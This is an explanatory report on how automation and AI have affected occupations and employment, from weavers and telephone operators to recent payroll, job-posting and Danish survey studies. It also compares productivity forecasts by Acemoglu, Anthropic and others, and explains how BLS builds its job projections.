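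In the formal model, tasks have a difficulty *t* between 0 and 1, and workers' expertise *e* is spread evenly over the same range. A worker can do a task only if *e* ≥ *t*. Machines can do every task up to difficulty *I*, which rises over time. Each occupation also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do but machines cannot.

In an occupation whose hardest task has difficulty 0.6, 40 percent of workers can do that task. While *I* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which can take years, machines take over the easier tasks, and the occupation's workers produce and earn more. When *I* reaches 0.6, only the generic tasks remain and the workers' expertise becomes worthless. Everyone now qualifies, newcomers enter, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled jobs. As automation continues, employment slowly shrinks again.

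Autor and Thompson's main example is two clerical jobs that looked easy to computerise in 1980. Pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that software took over | Filing, basic arithmetic and bookkeeping | Tracking stock, calculating prices |
| Tasks that remained | Difficult reconciliations, solving problems | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
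| Number in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Number in 2018 | 1.11 million (−32 percent) | 1.48 million (+175 percent) |
| Pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Pay in 2018 | $18.17 (+39 percent) | $12.43 (−13 percent) |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 percent more. The number of inventory clerks grew while the job got worse, so a count of jobs alone would make the occupation look like a great success of the computer age. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) quotes an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse who said in 2013 that "we don't think for ourselves". Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and Autor and Thompson think the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

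### How well the theory fits

Both examples have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, so that higher productivity reduced employment, as it did in the cotton industry once people had enough cloth. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for every occupation's output is elastic. The rise in clerks' pay seems to support their explanation, since weaker demand alone would have lowered pay. But if firms mainly shed their least skilled clerks, average pay could have risen without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what it pays, but could not do so with confidence.

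Inventory clerks probably also benefited from the growth of online shopping. If hours per clerk stayed the same, employers spent about 2.4 times as much on inventory clerks in 2018 as in 1980, after inflation. Making the job easier to enter would have raised spending only if lower pay led employers to hire many more clerks, whereas new warehouses would have raised it in any case.

To test the theory on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured how hard each task is by the words in its official description, reasoning that specialists use words that are rare in general but common in their field. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. The measure predicts pay well overall but gives some strange results. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists,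 and executives score low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

From 1980 to 2018, pay rose faster and employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks became more expert. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) went with about 5 percent fewer jobs. By contrast, 10 percent more tasks went with 14 percent more jobs and 3 percent higher pay. These averages are a poor guide to any one occupation, since the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth.

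Because occupations can gain or lose tasks for many reasons, Autor and Thompson also calculated how the expertise each job required in 1977 would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared. As the theory predicts, pay rose where the routine tasks were the easy ones and fell where they were the hard ones. Employment showed no clear effect until they removed four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They had already left out bank tellers, typists and mail carriers, because every task in those jobs counted as routine, which would have left nothing to measure.

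The theory therefore works best for jobs in which people still do many of the tasks. It is least informative about the jobs that machines could take over almost completely, which worry forecasters most.

### Telephone operators

Telephone callers once had to ask an operator to connect them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Every new subscriber was someone all the existing ones could call, so the work grew faster than the network. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most American telephone service, was the country's largest employer, and operators, most of them young women, made up about half of its staff. The dial telephone let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the line was connected.

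Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's records and local newspapers to find out when each city switched to dial service. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. The timing was partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

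These losses did not show up in the national count for a decade. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although by then 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials. By 1940, 60 percent had dials and the number of operators had fallen to 153,000. Over the 1930s, the number of operators on private switchboards, in places such as hotels and hospitals, rose from 23,000 to 41,000, which offset more than half of that decline.

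A dialled local call needs no operator, so higher demand for calls could not save the jobs that dialling replaced. AT&T adopted dialling mainly to slow the growth of its costs in large networks, and Feigenbaum and Gross find that the productivity gains were low, which left little saving to pass on to customers. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience. Young, white, American-born women fell from 59 percent of the industry's operators in 1930 to 28 percent in 1940. This fits Autor and Thompson's account of a job that loses its easy tasks, but the number of operators still collapsed after 1980.

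Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees, which show married names, to follow individual women from one census to the next. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not. Operators over 25 fared worst. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job, and those who did work tended to be in lower-paid occupations. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

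Young women who entered the labour market later did better. Their overall employment rate did not fall, because they found work as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs took place in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Among translators, by contrast, most of the estimated loss so far falls on people who never entered the occupation.

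The changeover from manual to automatic telephone exchanges took almost a century. The automatic switch dates from 1889, AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and the last manual exchange in its system closed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to how many other activities depended on operators. AT&T had to change its telephones, numbers, directories and billing before the switches were useful. Even then, they paid off only in large markets, and small towns had to wait until the technology improved or their populations grew.

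### The cases compared

The table covers the United States. Where nobody has measured how much of the work machines took over, it describes the tasks.

| Occupation | Work that machines took over | What held the number up | Output per worker | End of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton weavers | 96 to 98 percent of labour per yard | Elastic demand for cloth, later population growth | Rose more than 25-fold | About 1920: people had enough cloth |
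| Bank tellers | Much of the cash handling | More branches, a larger population | Probably rose | About 2007: financial crisis, then mobile banking |
| Radiologists | Very little so far | More scans per patient, approval and payment rules | Flat from 2018 to 2024 | Still growing in the latest counts |
| Airline pilots | Most of the hands-on flying | Crew rules, more flights | Rose when crews went from three to two, then flat | Still growing in 2023 |
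| Truck drivers | Almost none | More freight, machines not ready | Not affected by automation | Still growing in 2023 |
| Translators and interpreters | Much of the drafting of written text | Trade, migration, language laws | Probably rose for written text | About 2023: better software, weaker demand or both |
| Software developers | Part of the coding, which is about 30 percent of the work | Tasks other than coding, spending on AI | No clear rise in finished work | Still growing slowly |
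| Accountants | Calculation | Demand for more analysis | Probably rose | Recent years: too few recruits |
| Accounting clerks | Filing, arithmetic, basic bookkeeping | Too little to prevent a decline | Probably rose | Shrank by 32 percent from 1980 to 2018 |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing | Easier entry, online shopping | Probably rose | Still growing in 2018 |
| Insurance underwriters | Not known | Not known | Not known | Still growing in 2021 |
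| Telephone operators | Nearly all local calls | A growing network that was still mostly manual | Rose | About 1930: dialling spread |

In nearly all the jobs that grew, demand was rising for reasons other than automation, such as population growth, more foreign trade or doctors ordering more scans. Each unit of the product still took some of a worker's time, so higher demand meant more work. Both conditions held for telephone operators until their city got dial service.

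The occupations that grew differ most in how much labour machines had saved. Only weavers had both an enormous rise in output per worker and a century of job growth. Tellers, translators and accountants probably became more productive while their numbers rose, but the evidence that lower prices created the extra jobs is weak for all three. Machines had barely begun to save labour in radiology and truck driving, and crew rules kept the pilot labour on each flight from falling further.

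Pay did not always rise and fall with employment. Both rose for radiologists. The number of tellers, translators and inventory clerks grew for years, but their real pay fell during at least part of that time, as handloom weavers' pay had. The number of accounting clerks fell while their average pay rose.

Bank tellers and telephone operators lost jobs when customers could complete whole transactions without them, using banking apps or dial telephones. Both declines were hard to predict from employment figures. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose 35 percent in the ten years before it began to fall, and the number of tellers rose 15 percent in the five years to 2007.

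## Whether exposure predicted employment across all occupations

The occupations in the previous sections are not a fair sample, so they don't show how often exposed occupations grow. Bank tellers and radiologists became famous because forecasters had judged them automatable and their numbers then grew, while telephone operators are a standard example because their job collapsed. Growth is also common, with 58 percent of the 669 American occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could follow from 1999 to 2018 gaining workers. Anyone looking for growing occupations with high automation scores would therefore find plenty, even if the scores predicted employment fairly well.

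Handel's 2022 review for the Bureau examined 27 occupations that widely cited works on robots and AI had named as at risk. Together they grew 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, against 6.6 percent for all jobs. But three occupations account for nearly all of the gain: fast-food and counter workers, customer service representatives, and labourers who move freight and stock. The others together grew 0.1 percent. Of the 26 occupations with figures for both years, 14 grew, but only 10 grew faster than total employment. The number of telemarketers halved, and the number of computer programmers fell by 41 percent.

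Handel's list is not a fair sample either, because writers on automation choose vivid examples. The better tests cover every occupation and compare the more exposed ones with the rest.

### Tests of the 2013 scores

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with what happened to 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk (a score of 0.7 or more) grew by about 7.4 percent, and the others by 10.9 percent. The gap of 3.5 points could be due to chance. If it were real and lasted for twenty years, the high-risk occupations would shrink by about 12 percent relative to the others. That is far less than the loss of 47 percent of jobs that many readers took from the 2013 paper.

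Using the full range of scores gives a clearer result. Occupations with a score of 1 grew 6.6 points less than those with a score of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

Coelli and Borland then asked whether the scores added anything to an older method, which sorts jobs by whether their tasks are routine and whether they are manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once they took this sorting into account, the effect of the scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The 2013 scores were therefore useful mainly where they agreed with what economists already knew. Automation may still have had an effect, since routine work is the kind that computers take over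 most easily.

One reason may be that some of the scores are odd. Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as something machines lacked, yet Coelli and Borland found that jobs needing more of it got higher automation scores. Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people, were in the high-risk group, and their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in the five years. The size of the high-risk group also depends on the cut-off score. It includes 64 percent of workers at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9.

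*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), by the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, ran a similar test on Ireland for the same five years. It used only the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand, sorted into broad groups such as drivers or metal workers. The groups labelled fully automatable did worse than those labelled not automatable, and their share of all employees fell by 2 percent on average. A group whose share fell by that much could still have grown. If total employment rose by 10 percent, for example, the group would have nearly 8 percent more workers. The groups are also so broad that each mixes occupations with different scores.

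The think tank ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between high scores and job loss. Squaring this shows that the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in job loss, somewhat more than Coelli and Borland found. ITIF does not explain its method, so the longer period may not be the reason for the difference.

All these tests cover less than half of Frey and Osborne's two decades, and Frey and Osborne did not set out to forecast employment.

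### Two centuries of patents

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer period, from 1850 to 2010. They had a language model describe the tasks in each US census occupation for every decade, then measured how closely each description resembled the text of patents from the same period. They counted tasks with a close match as exposed to new technology.

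Occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average had slower employment growth afterwards. But between two occupations with the same average exposure, the one whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks had faster growth. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to workers' ability to shift their time to their other tasks. For example, an academic economist has plenty of other work when a tool fills in expense reports, while local telephone operators had few other tasks once callers could dial for themselves.

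New technology could be a response to trends in an occupation rather than their cause, for example if firms invent machines because they cannot find workers. To guard against this, Schmidt and colleagues used inventions that began in other fields. Breakthroughs in information storage, for instance, led to better computing machines in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with the market for clerks.

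The pattern held in most periods but not from 1880 to 1920, when the census changed how it defined occupations. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout, while exposure of mental tasks was associated with job gains until about the 1960s and losses after that.

Evidence from before and just after ChatGPT's release fits the same account. Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers* (2025) describes research by Hampole and three of the same economists on 58 million LinkedIn profiles from 2014 to 2023. Demand fell for jobs more exposed to AI, but other effects offset this, and the net effect on employment was close to zero.

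### Payroll records since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on current AI comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms continuously in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

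Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job loss in these figures.

They found a large gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in this age group fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

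Changes in employment also differed by how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment fell among young workers in the first group and rose slightly among workers over 40 in the second.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt:

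- When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth halved, from 18 points to 9. Either something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, or AI is replacing what people learn at college. Hardly any of the least exposed jobs employ many graduates, so the data cannot easily separate the two.
- The most exposed jobs for young people had boomed in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that advantage by late 2022 and have fallen another 17 points since, so the end of the boom explains less than half of the total fall.
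- The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, when the payroll data show 13. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms. They disagree for education, health care and public administration, where the survey has young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others.

The survey covers the whole country, while ADP's data come disproportionately from large firms. Young people who could not get a job at those firms may have found one elsewhere. The 19 percent figure is therefore good evidence about established employers but probably overstates the loss in the whole economy. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain since 2022.

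### Job postings and AI agents

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, published in late November 2026, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues looked for the effect of AI agents using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Agents that call outside software accounted for 0.3 percent of the text OpenRouter processed in January 2025 and 77 percent by September 2026.

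Borri and colleagues measured the exposure of firms rather than occupations. They counted a firm as more exposed if its share price tended to rise in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, after adjusting for overall stock market movements. They compared this measure with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed American companies. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, postings grew 2.1 percent less over the next six months and 3.2 percent less over nine months. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7 percent. This difference was concentrated in jobs that needed less than six years of experience. Postings for senior jobs showed no clear effect, and advertised wages did not fall.

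The timing supports the idea that agents were responsible, because the more exposed firms had not been posting fewer jobs before the release. But the measure may also be picking up something else, since a share price reflects everything investors think about a company, and the estimated effect was largest in the health industry, where one would not expect agents to replace staff first. Borri and colleagues also tried the usual occupational exposure scores, which predicted little about firms' postings.

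### The Danish study

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the strongest study that found no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore compare chatbot users with non-users in the same kinds of job, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

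Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them a lot of time. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they hired or lost.

Denmark had fewer young people in exposed jobs, as in the American payroll data, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms that had taken up chatbots were not driving the decline. This weakens the case that AI caused it, because one would expect the firms that use AI to cut back most. AI could still be responsible if firms without chatbots stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later, or if they lost business to firms that had them. Comparing firms with and without chatbots would miss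 both effects.

The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on jobs in their first two years. Its records end in December 2024, when agents were still rare, so it provides little evidence about the agents that Borri and colleagues studied.

### How often an exposed occupation grew

John Burn-Murdoch, the chief data reporter of the Financial Times, wrote in the April 2026 column *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses* that the occupations most exposed to AI "are as likely to have grown as to have shrunk". The column does not give the period or the measure of exposure, but the other studies give similar or lower figures.

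| Occupations | Period | Share that grew |
|---|---|---|
| All 669 in the US that the Bureau could follow | 1999–2018 | 58 percent |
| 26 in the US that writers had named as at risk | 2008–2018 | 54 percent |
| Irish groups labelled fully automatable (share of all employees) | 2013–2018 | Almost 40 percent |
| US jobs least exposed to AI, ages 22 to 25 | 2022–2026 | About 60 percent |
| US jobs most exposed to AI, ages 22 to 25 | 2022–2026 | About 30 percent |

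About half of highly exposed occupations therefore grew, a slightly smaller share than among ordinary occupations. In most of the studies they also grew more slowly, by 3.5 points over five years in Coelli and Borland's data and by 2 points over three and a half years in the payroll data for all ages. If most other occupations are growing, growth in only half of the exposed ones is weak, so Burn-Murdoch's finding is compatible with AI having slowed them.

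The growth of tellers and radiologists was not highly unusual, but it doesn't show that exposure is harmless. The average gap in growth between more and less exposed occupations is small compared with the differences between individual occupations, so a high exposure score is a poor predictor of whether a particular occupation will grow.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how quickly different measures respond. Suppose a firm normally hires a tenth of its staff every six months. If it posts 5 percent fewer jobs and hires 5 percent fewer people, its headcount after six months is only 0.5 percent lower than it would have been. Borri and colleagues could detect a 5 percent fall in postings, but most studies of headcount could not detect a 0.5 percent fall.

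As with software developers, a fall in employment among the young barely changes the total, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. This is also why Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* could report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

The choice of exposure measure can change the size and even the sign of the result. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) points out that the customers of any one AI company are not typical of the workforce, which distorts measures built from their queries. On one such measure, more exposed occupations had lower growth in the Bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034. Reweighting the measure to match the workforce shrank the slope of that relation by nearly half, from −0.70 to −0.38.

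*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found the opposite relation in a panel of many countries, where more exposed occupation groups grew faster. But the panel had only nine groups, and one of them, professionals, combines software developers with doctors and teachers. Professional jobs have been growing for decades for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap for young workers in the payroll data depends less on the measure of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent with each.

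Higher interest rates fit the start of the slump in software hiring, and they are also the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the gap among young workers. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past changes in rates. The jobs that react most, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Taking rates into account left the gap almost unchanged, and it kept widening after rates started to fall.

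The test is limited because its estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they could miss the effect on software companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a better check on this point by leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, and the gap for young workers remained.

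## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI's economic effects

Economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy usually start from exposure scores and multiply them by a few other fractions. The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They rely on Hulten's theorem, under which a cheaper task benefits the economy in proportion to that task's share of the total. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out the calculation, which in simplified notation is

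$$\text{TFP gain} \approx a \times f \times \ell \times \pi$$

Here *a* is the share of the wage bill that pays for tasks AI can do, *f* is the fraction of those tasks that firms would find worth automating, *ℓ* is labour's share of costs, and *π* is the proportion of labour saved on each automated task.

### A low forecast and a high one

Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024. He started from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, in which 19.9 percent of tasks were within AI's reach, but estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only 4.6 percent within a decade, which makes *f* about 0.23. He put the average saving at about 14 percent of a task's cost, or about a quarter of its labour if labour makes up 57 percent of costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.06 percent a year. In Fortune (2024) he acknowledged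 "a huge degree of uncertainty", since models might soon do far more than 4.6 percent of tasks or transform science.

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed since then, although AI has improved greatly. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with about 5 percent of tasks automated (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argues that most studies measure AI on easy, well-defined tasks that are not typical of the economy, and that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can.

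Anthropic used the same theorem in November 2025 and got a gain about 16 times as large. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with AI. The average saving was about 80 percent. If every American firm adopted 2025 models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP by an extra 1.1 percent.

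Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the saving on each task. Anthropic treats an 80 percent saving, which is a fivefold speed-up, as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61. A gain of 1.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 18 percent, so tasks with that saving would have to make up about 11 percent of the wage bill (0.18 ÷ 1.61). That share is 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, while the gain per task is more than six times his.

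The gain per task is also the less certain number. Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking or correcting its work outside the conversation, and randomised trials have found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases a loss. In Anthropic's test on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the test covered only estimates of how long tasks take without AI, not how long they take with it.

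Anthropic revised the forecast in January 2026 to allow for tasks that Claude fails to complete. The predicted boost to annual labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using data from its chatbot, and to 1.0 using data from its business customers. Both versions assume that models will not improve for ten years, but models have already improved.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a still higher figure, a total gain of 19.9 percent. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. Including Acemoglu's *f* of 0.23, which the calculation omits, cuts the result to 4.6 percent. The calculation also treats a gain in output per hour as a cost saving. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time per unit, and using 64 percent in place of 175.1 percent lowers the total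 to about 1.7 percent.

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the OECD, extended Acemoglu's method and arrived at a range between his forecast and Anthropic's first one. himaginary (2025) reproduces their abstract in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog.

| Forecast | Extra TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 and 2026 | about 0.06 points |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.3 to 0.9 points |
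| Anthropic, allowing for failed tasks | about 0.6 to 0.7 points |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about 1.8 points |

National statistics may be starting to support the higher forecasts. In March 2026, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the American figures showed signs of gains from AI.

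### Which step each case tests

The cases of truck drivers and radiologists test estimates of *a*, the share of tasks a machine can do. Forecasters in 2016 and 2017 set it too high because they assumed that software that did well on a known route or a test set would soon do as well everywhere. Estimates today are probably too low. Acemoglu's 19.9 percent comes from ratings made in 2023, before coding agents could finish a task that takes a developer a day.

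The cases of telephone operators and airline pilots bear on *f*, the fraction worth automating. AT&T took decades to replace its operators, partly because dialling paid off only in large markets. The crew rule holds *f* at zero for pilots, however well the autopilot flies, and Medicare's rule on who reads a scan holds it near zero in radiology. Anthropic's forecast assumes that every firm adopts AI within ten years, so it doesn't account for such delays or rules.

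The saving per task, *π*, was small in several cases where the machine clearly worked. In Banker and Kauffman's study, the cash machine saved less than a third of one teller's job. Some translators find correcting a machine's draft harder than translating. At Aurora's target prices, driverless haulage might be only about 3 percent cheaper than haulage with a driver.

Firms whose software engineers wrote 30 percent more code did not clearly finish more work, because review became the bottleneck. Forecasts based on Hulten's theorem can miss this effect because they add up the savings on separate tasks as though each counted in full. Economists have built growth models that account for such bottlenecks, or "weak links".

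The theorem can also underestimate gains, as weaving shows. Suppose people spend 2 percent of their income on cloth and its cost falls by 96 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 1.9 percent, which is about right if people buy no more cloth. If they keep spending 2 percent of their income on cloth, they get 25 times as much and the gain is nearly 7 percent. The gain is larger still if demand is more elastic.

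*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different objection, that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on research and development, which could matter more than cheaper office work. Only some software developers among the occupations in these cases do research for a living, so the cases provide little evidence about that effect.

### The same job growth with different output

Employment figures can't show which forecast is right, because an occupation can grow in two ways that imply very different amounts of output. In demand-led growth, machines cut labour per unit, the product gets cheaper, and people buy so much more of it that total labour rises. In constraint-led growth, a rule, a liability or a task still left to people keeps labour per unit from falling, and the occupation grows because demand rises for some other reason.

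A hypothetical economy has only two industries, weaving and scan reading. Each has 100 workers, labour is the only cost, and the workforce grows by 15 percent. New looms halve the labour per yard of cloth, so the price halves, and with a price elasticity of 1.2 people buy 2.3 times as much. Radiologists get software that could halve the labour per scan, but the law requires them to read every scan as before. Demand for scans rises by 15 percent because the population is older.

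| | Weaving | Scan reading |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before | 100 | 100 |
| Change in labour per unit | −50 percent | none |
| Change in output | +130 percent | +15 percent |
| Workers after | 115 | 115 |
| Change in output per worker | +100 percent | none |

Both occupations grew by 15 percent. Total output rose by about 63 percent and output per worker by 41 percent, with all of the gain per worker coming from weaving. If a rule like the one for scans had applied to weaving, and demand for weaving had also risen by 15 percent, output per worker would not have risen. If both industries had worked like weaving, output per worker would have doubled. In either case, both occupations would still have grown by 15 percent.

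Output per worker is a better measure of AI's economic effect than employment. Radiologists read about as many examinations a day in early 2024 as in 2018, so the growth in their number was almost entirely constraint-led, which suggests that AI had not yet had much economic effect in radiology. The effect can also be large in an occupation that is shrinking. American cotton mills lost most of their workers after 1920, while output per hour kept rising at about the same pace as before. Output per worker misses some things that people value, such as the safety that a second pilot provides.

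Constraint-led growth can also reverse suddenly. Suppose the government in the example repeals the rule on scans. Labour per scan and the price both halve at once, but patients don't need many more scans. With an elasticity of 0.2, the number of radiologists drops from 115 to 66 while output per radiologist doubles. Forecasters who had extrapolated the earlier growth would have missed both changes.

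### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects jobs

Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. It first projects the labour force and the whole economy, then output and jobs in about 300 industries, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. AI affects the projections mainly at the last step, when staff decide whether an occupation's share of an industry's jobs will rise or fall.

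Suppose an insurance industry has a million workers, 100,000 of whom are claims adjusters. BLS expects the industry to grow by 3 percent and AI to lower the adjusters' share from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. It would then project 94,760 adjusters (9.2 percent of 1.03 million), a fall of about 5 percent. BLS actually projected that the number of claims adjusters would fall by 5.1 percent from 2024 to 2034, and it gives software and AI as the reason their share will shrink. It raised the projected share of other occupations, such as software developers.

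BLS staff choose which occupations to study for AI partly by their exposure scores, according to the agency's slides. They adjust the shares cautiously, and only where they find convincing evidence. In the 2024–34 projections, BLS expected AI to help reduce employment of customer service representatives by 5.5 percent and of general secretaries by 1.6 percent. It expected employment of radiologists to grow by 2.7 percent because of strong demand for health care, even as radiologists became more efficient.

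Two assumptions limit these projections. BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so that recessions don't distort the long-run picture. In the projections, AI can therefore move jobs between occupations but can't cause mass unemployment. BLS also assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and says its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change", so the projections would leave out a fast takeover of office work by AI even if it were likely.

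Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend BLS's caution with two examples. In the 2010s BLS decided not to lower its projections for truck drivers, despite the talk about driverless trucks, and the number of drivers grew. In 2004 it did lower its projection for people who process photographs, because digital cameras were already replacing film. It projected a 23.6 percent fall by 2014, but employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The loss was nearly three times as large as projected, even though BLS had clear evidence and acted on it.

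Something similar may be happening in offices. The Daily Herald reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, while BLS had projected a fall of 153,700 over ten years. General secretaries lost 31,030 jobs in that year, slightly more than the 30,800 projected for the decade. The yearly figures come from the employer survey and the projections use a broader count, so the two aren't exactly comparable, and the losses may not continue.

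BLS limits the effect of forecasting errors by redoing its projections every year. It projected 17.9 percent growth for software developers in its 2023–33 edition and had cut that to 10 percent by the August 2026 edition. That latest edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that all computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent, down from 10.1 percent, and that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0 percent, or 752,100. BLS still assumes a historical pace of change, although it concedes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that AI might make progress faster than in the past.

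The August edition also sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that these levels are not forecasts of job loss. Three of the five sources behind them rate AI's capabilities as of mid-2023 or earlier, and all five treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so they leave out bottlenecks.

### Job losses overestimated, AI underestimated

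Forecasts of job losses have mostly been too high. The losses that many readers expected from Frey and Osborne's scores have not happened. Radiologists are still in short supply, and almost all truck drivers still have their jobs.

Some forecasts about AI itself have erred in the opposite direction, underestimating its progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

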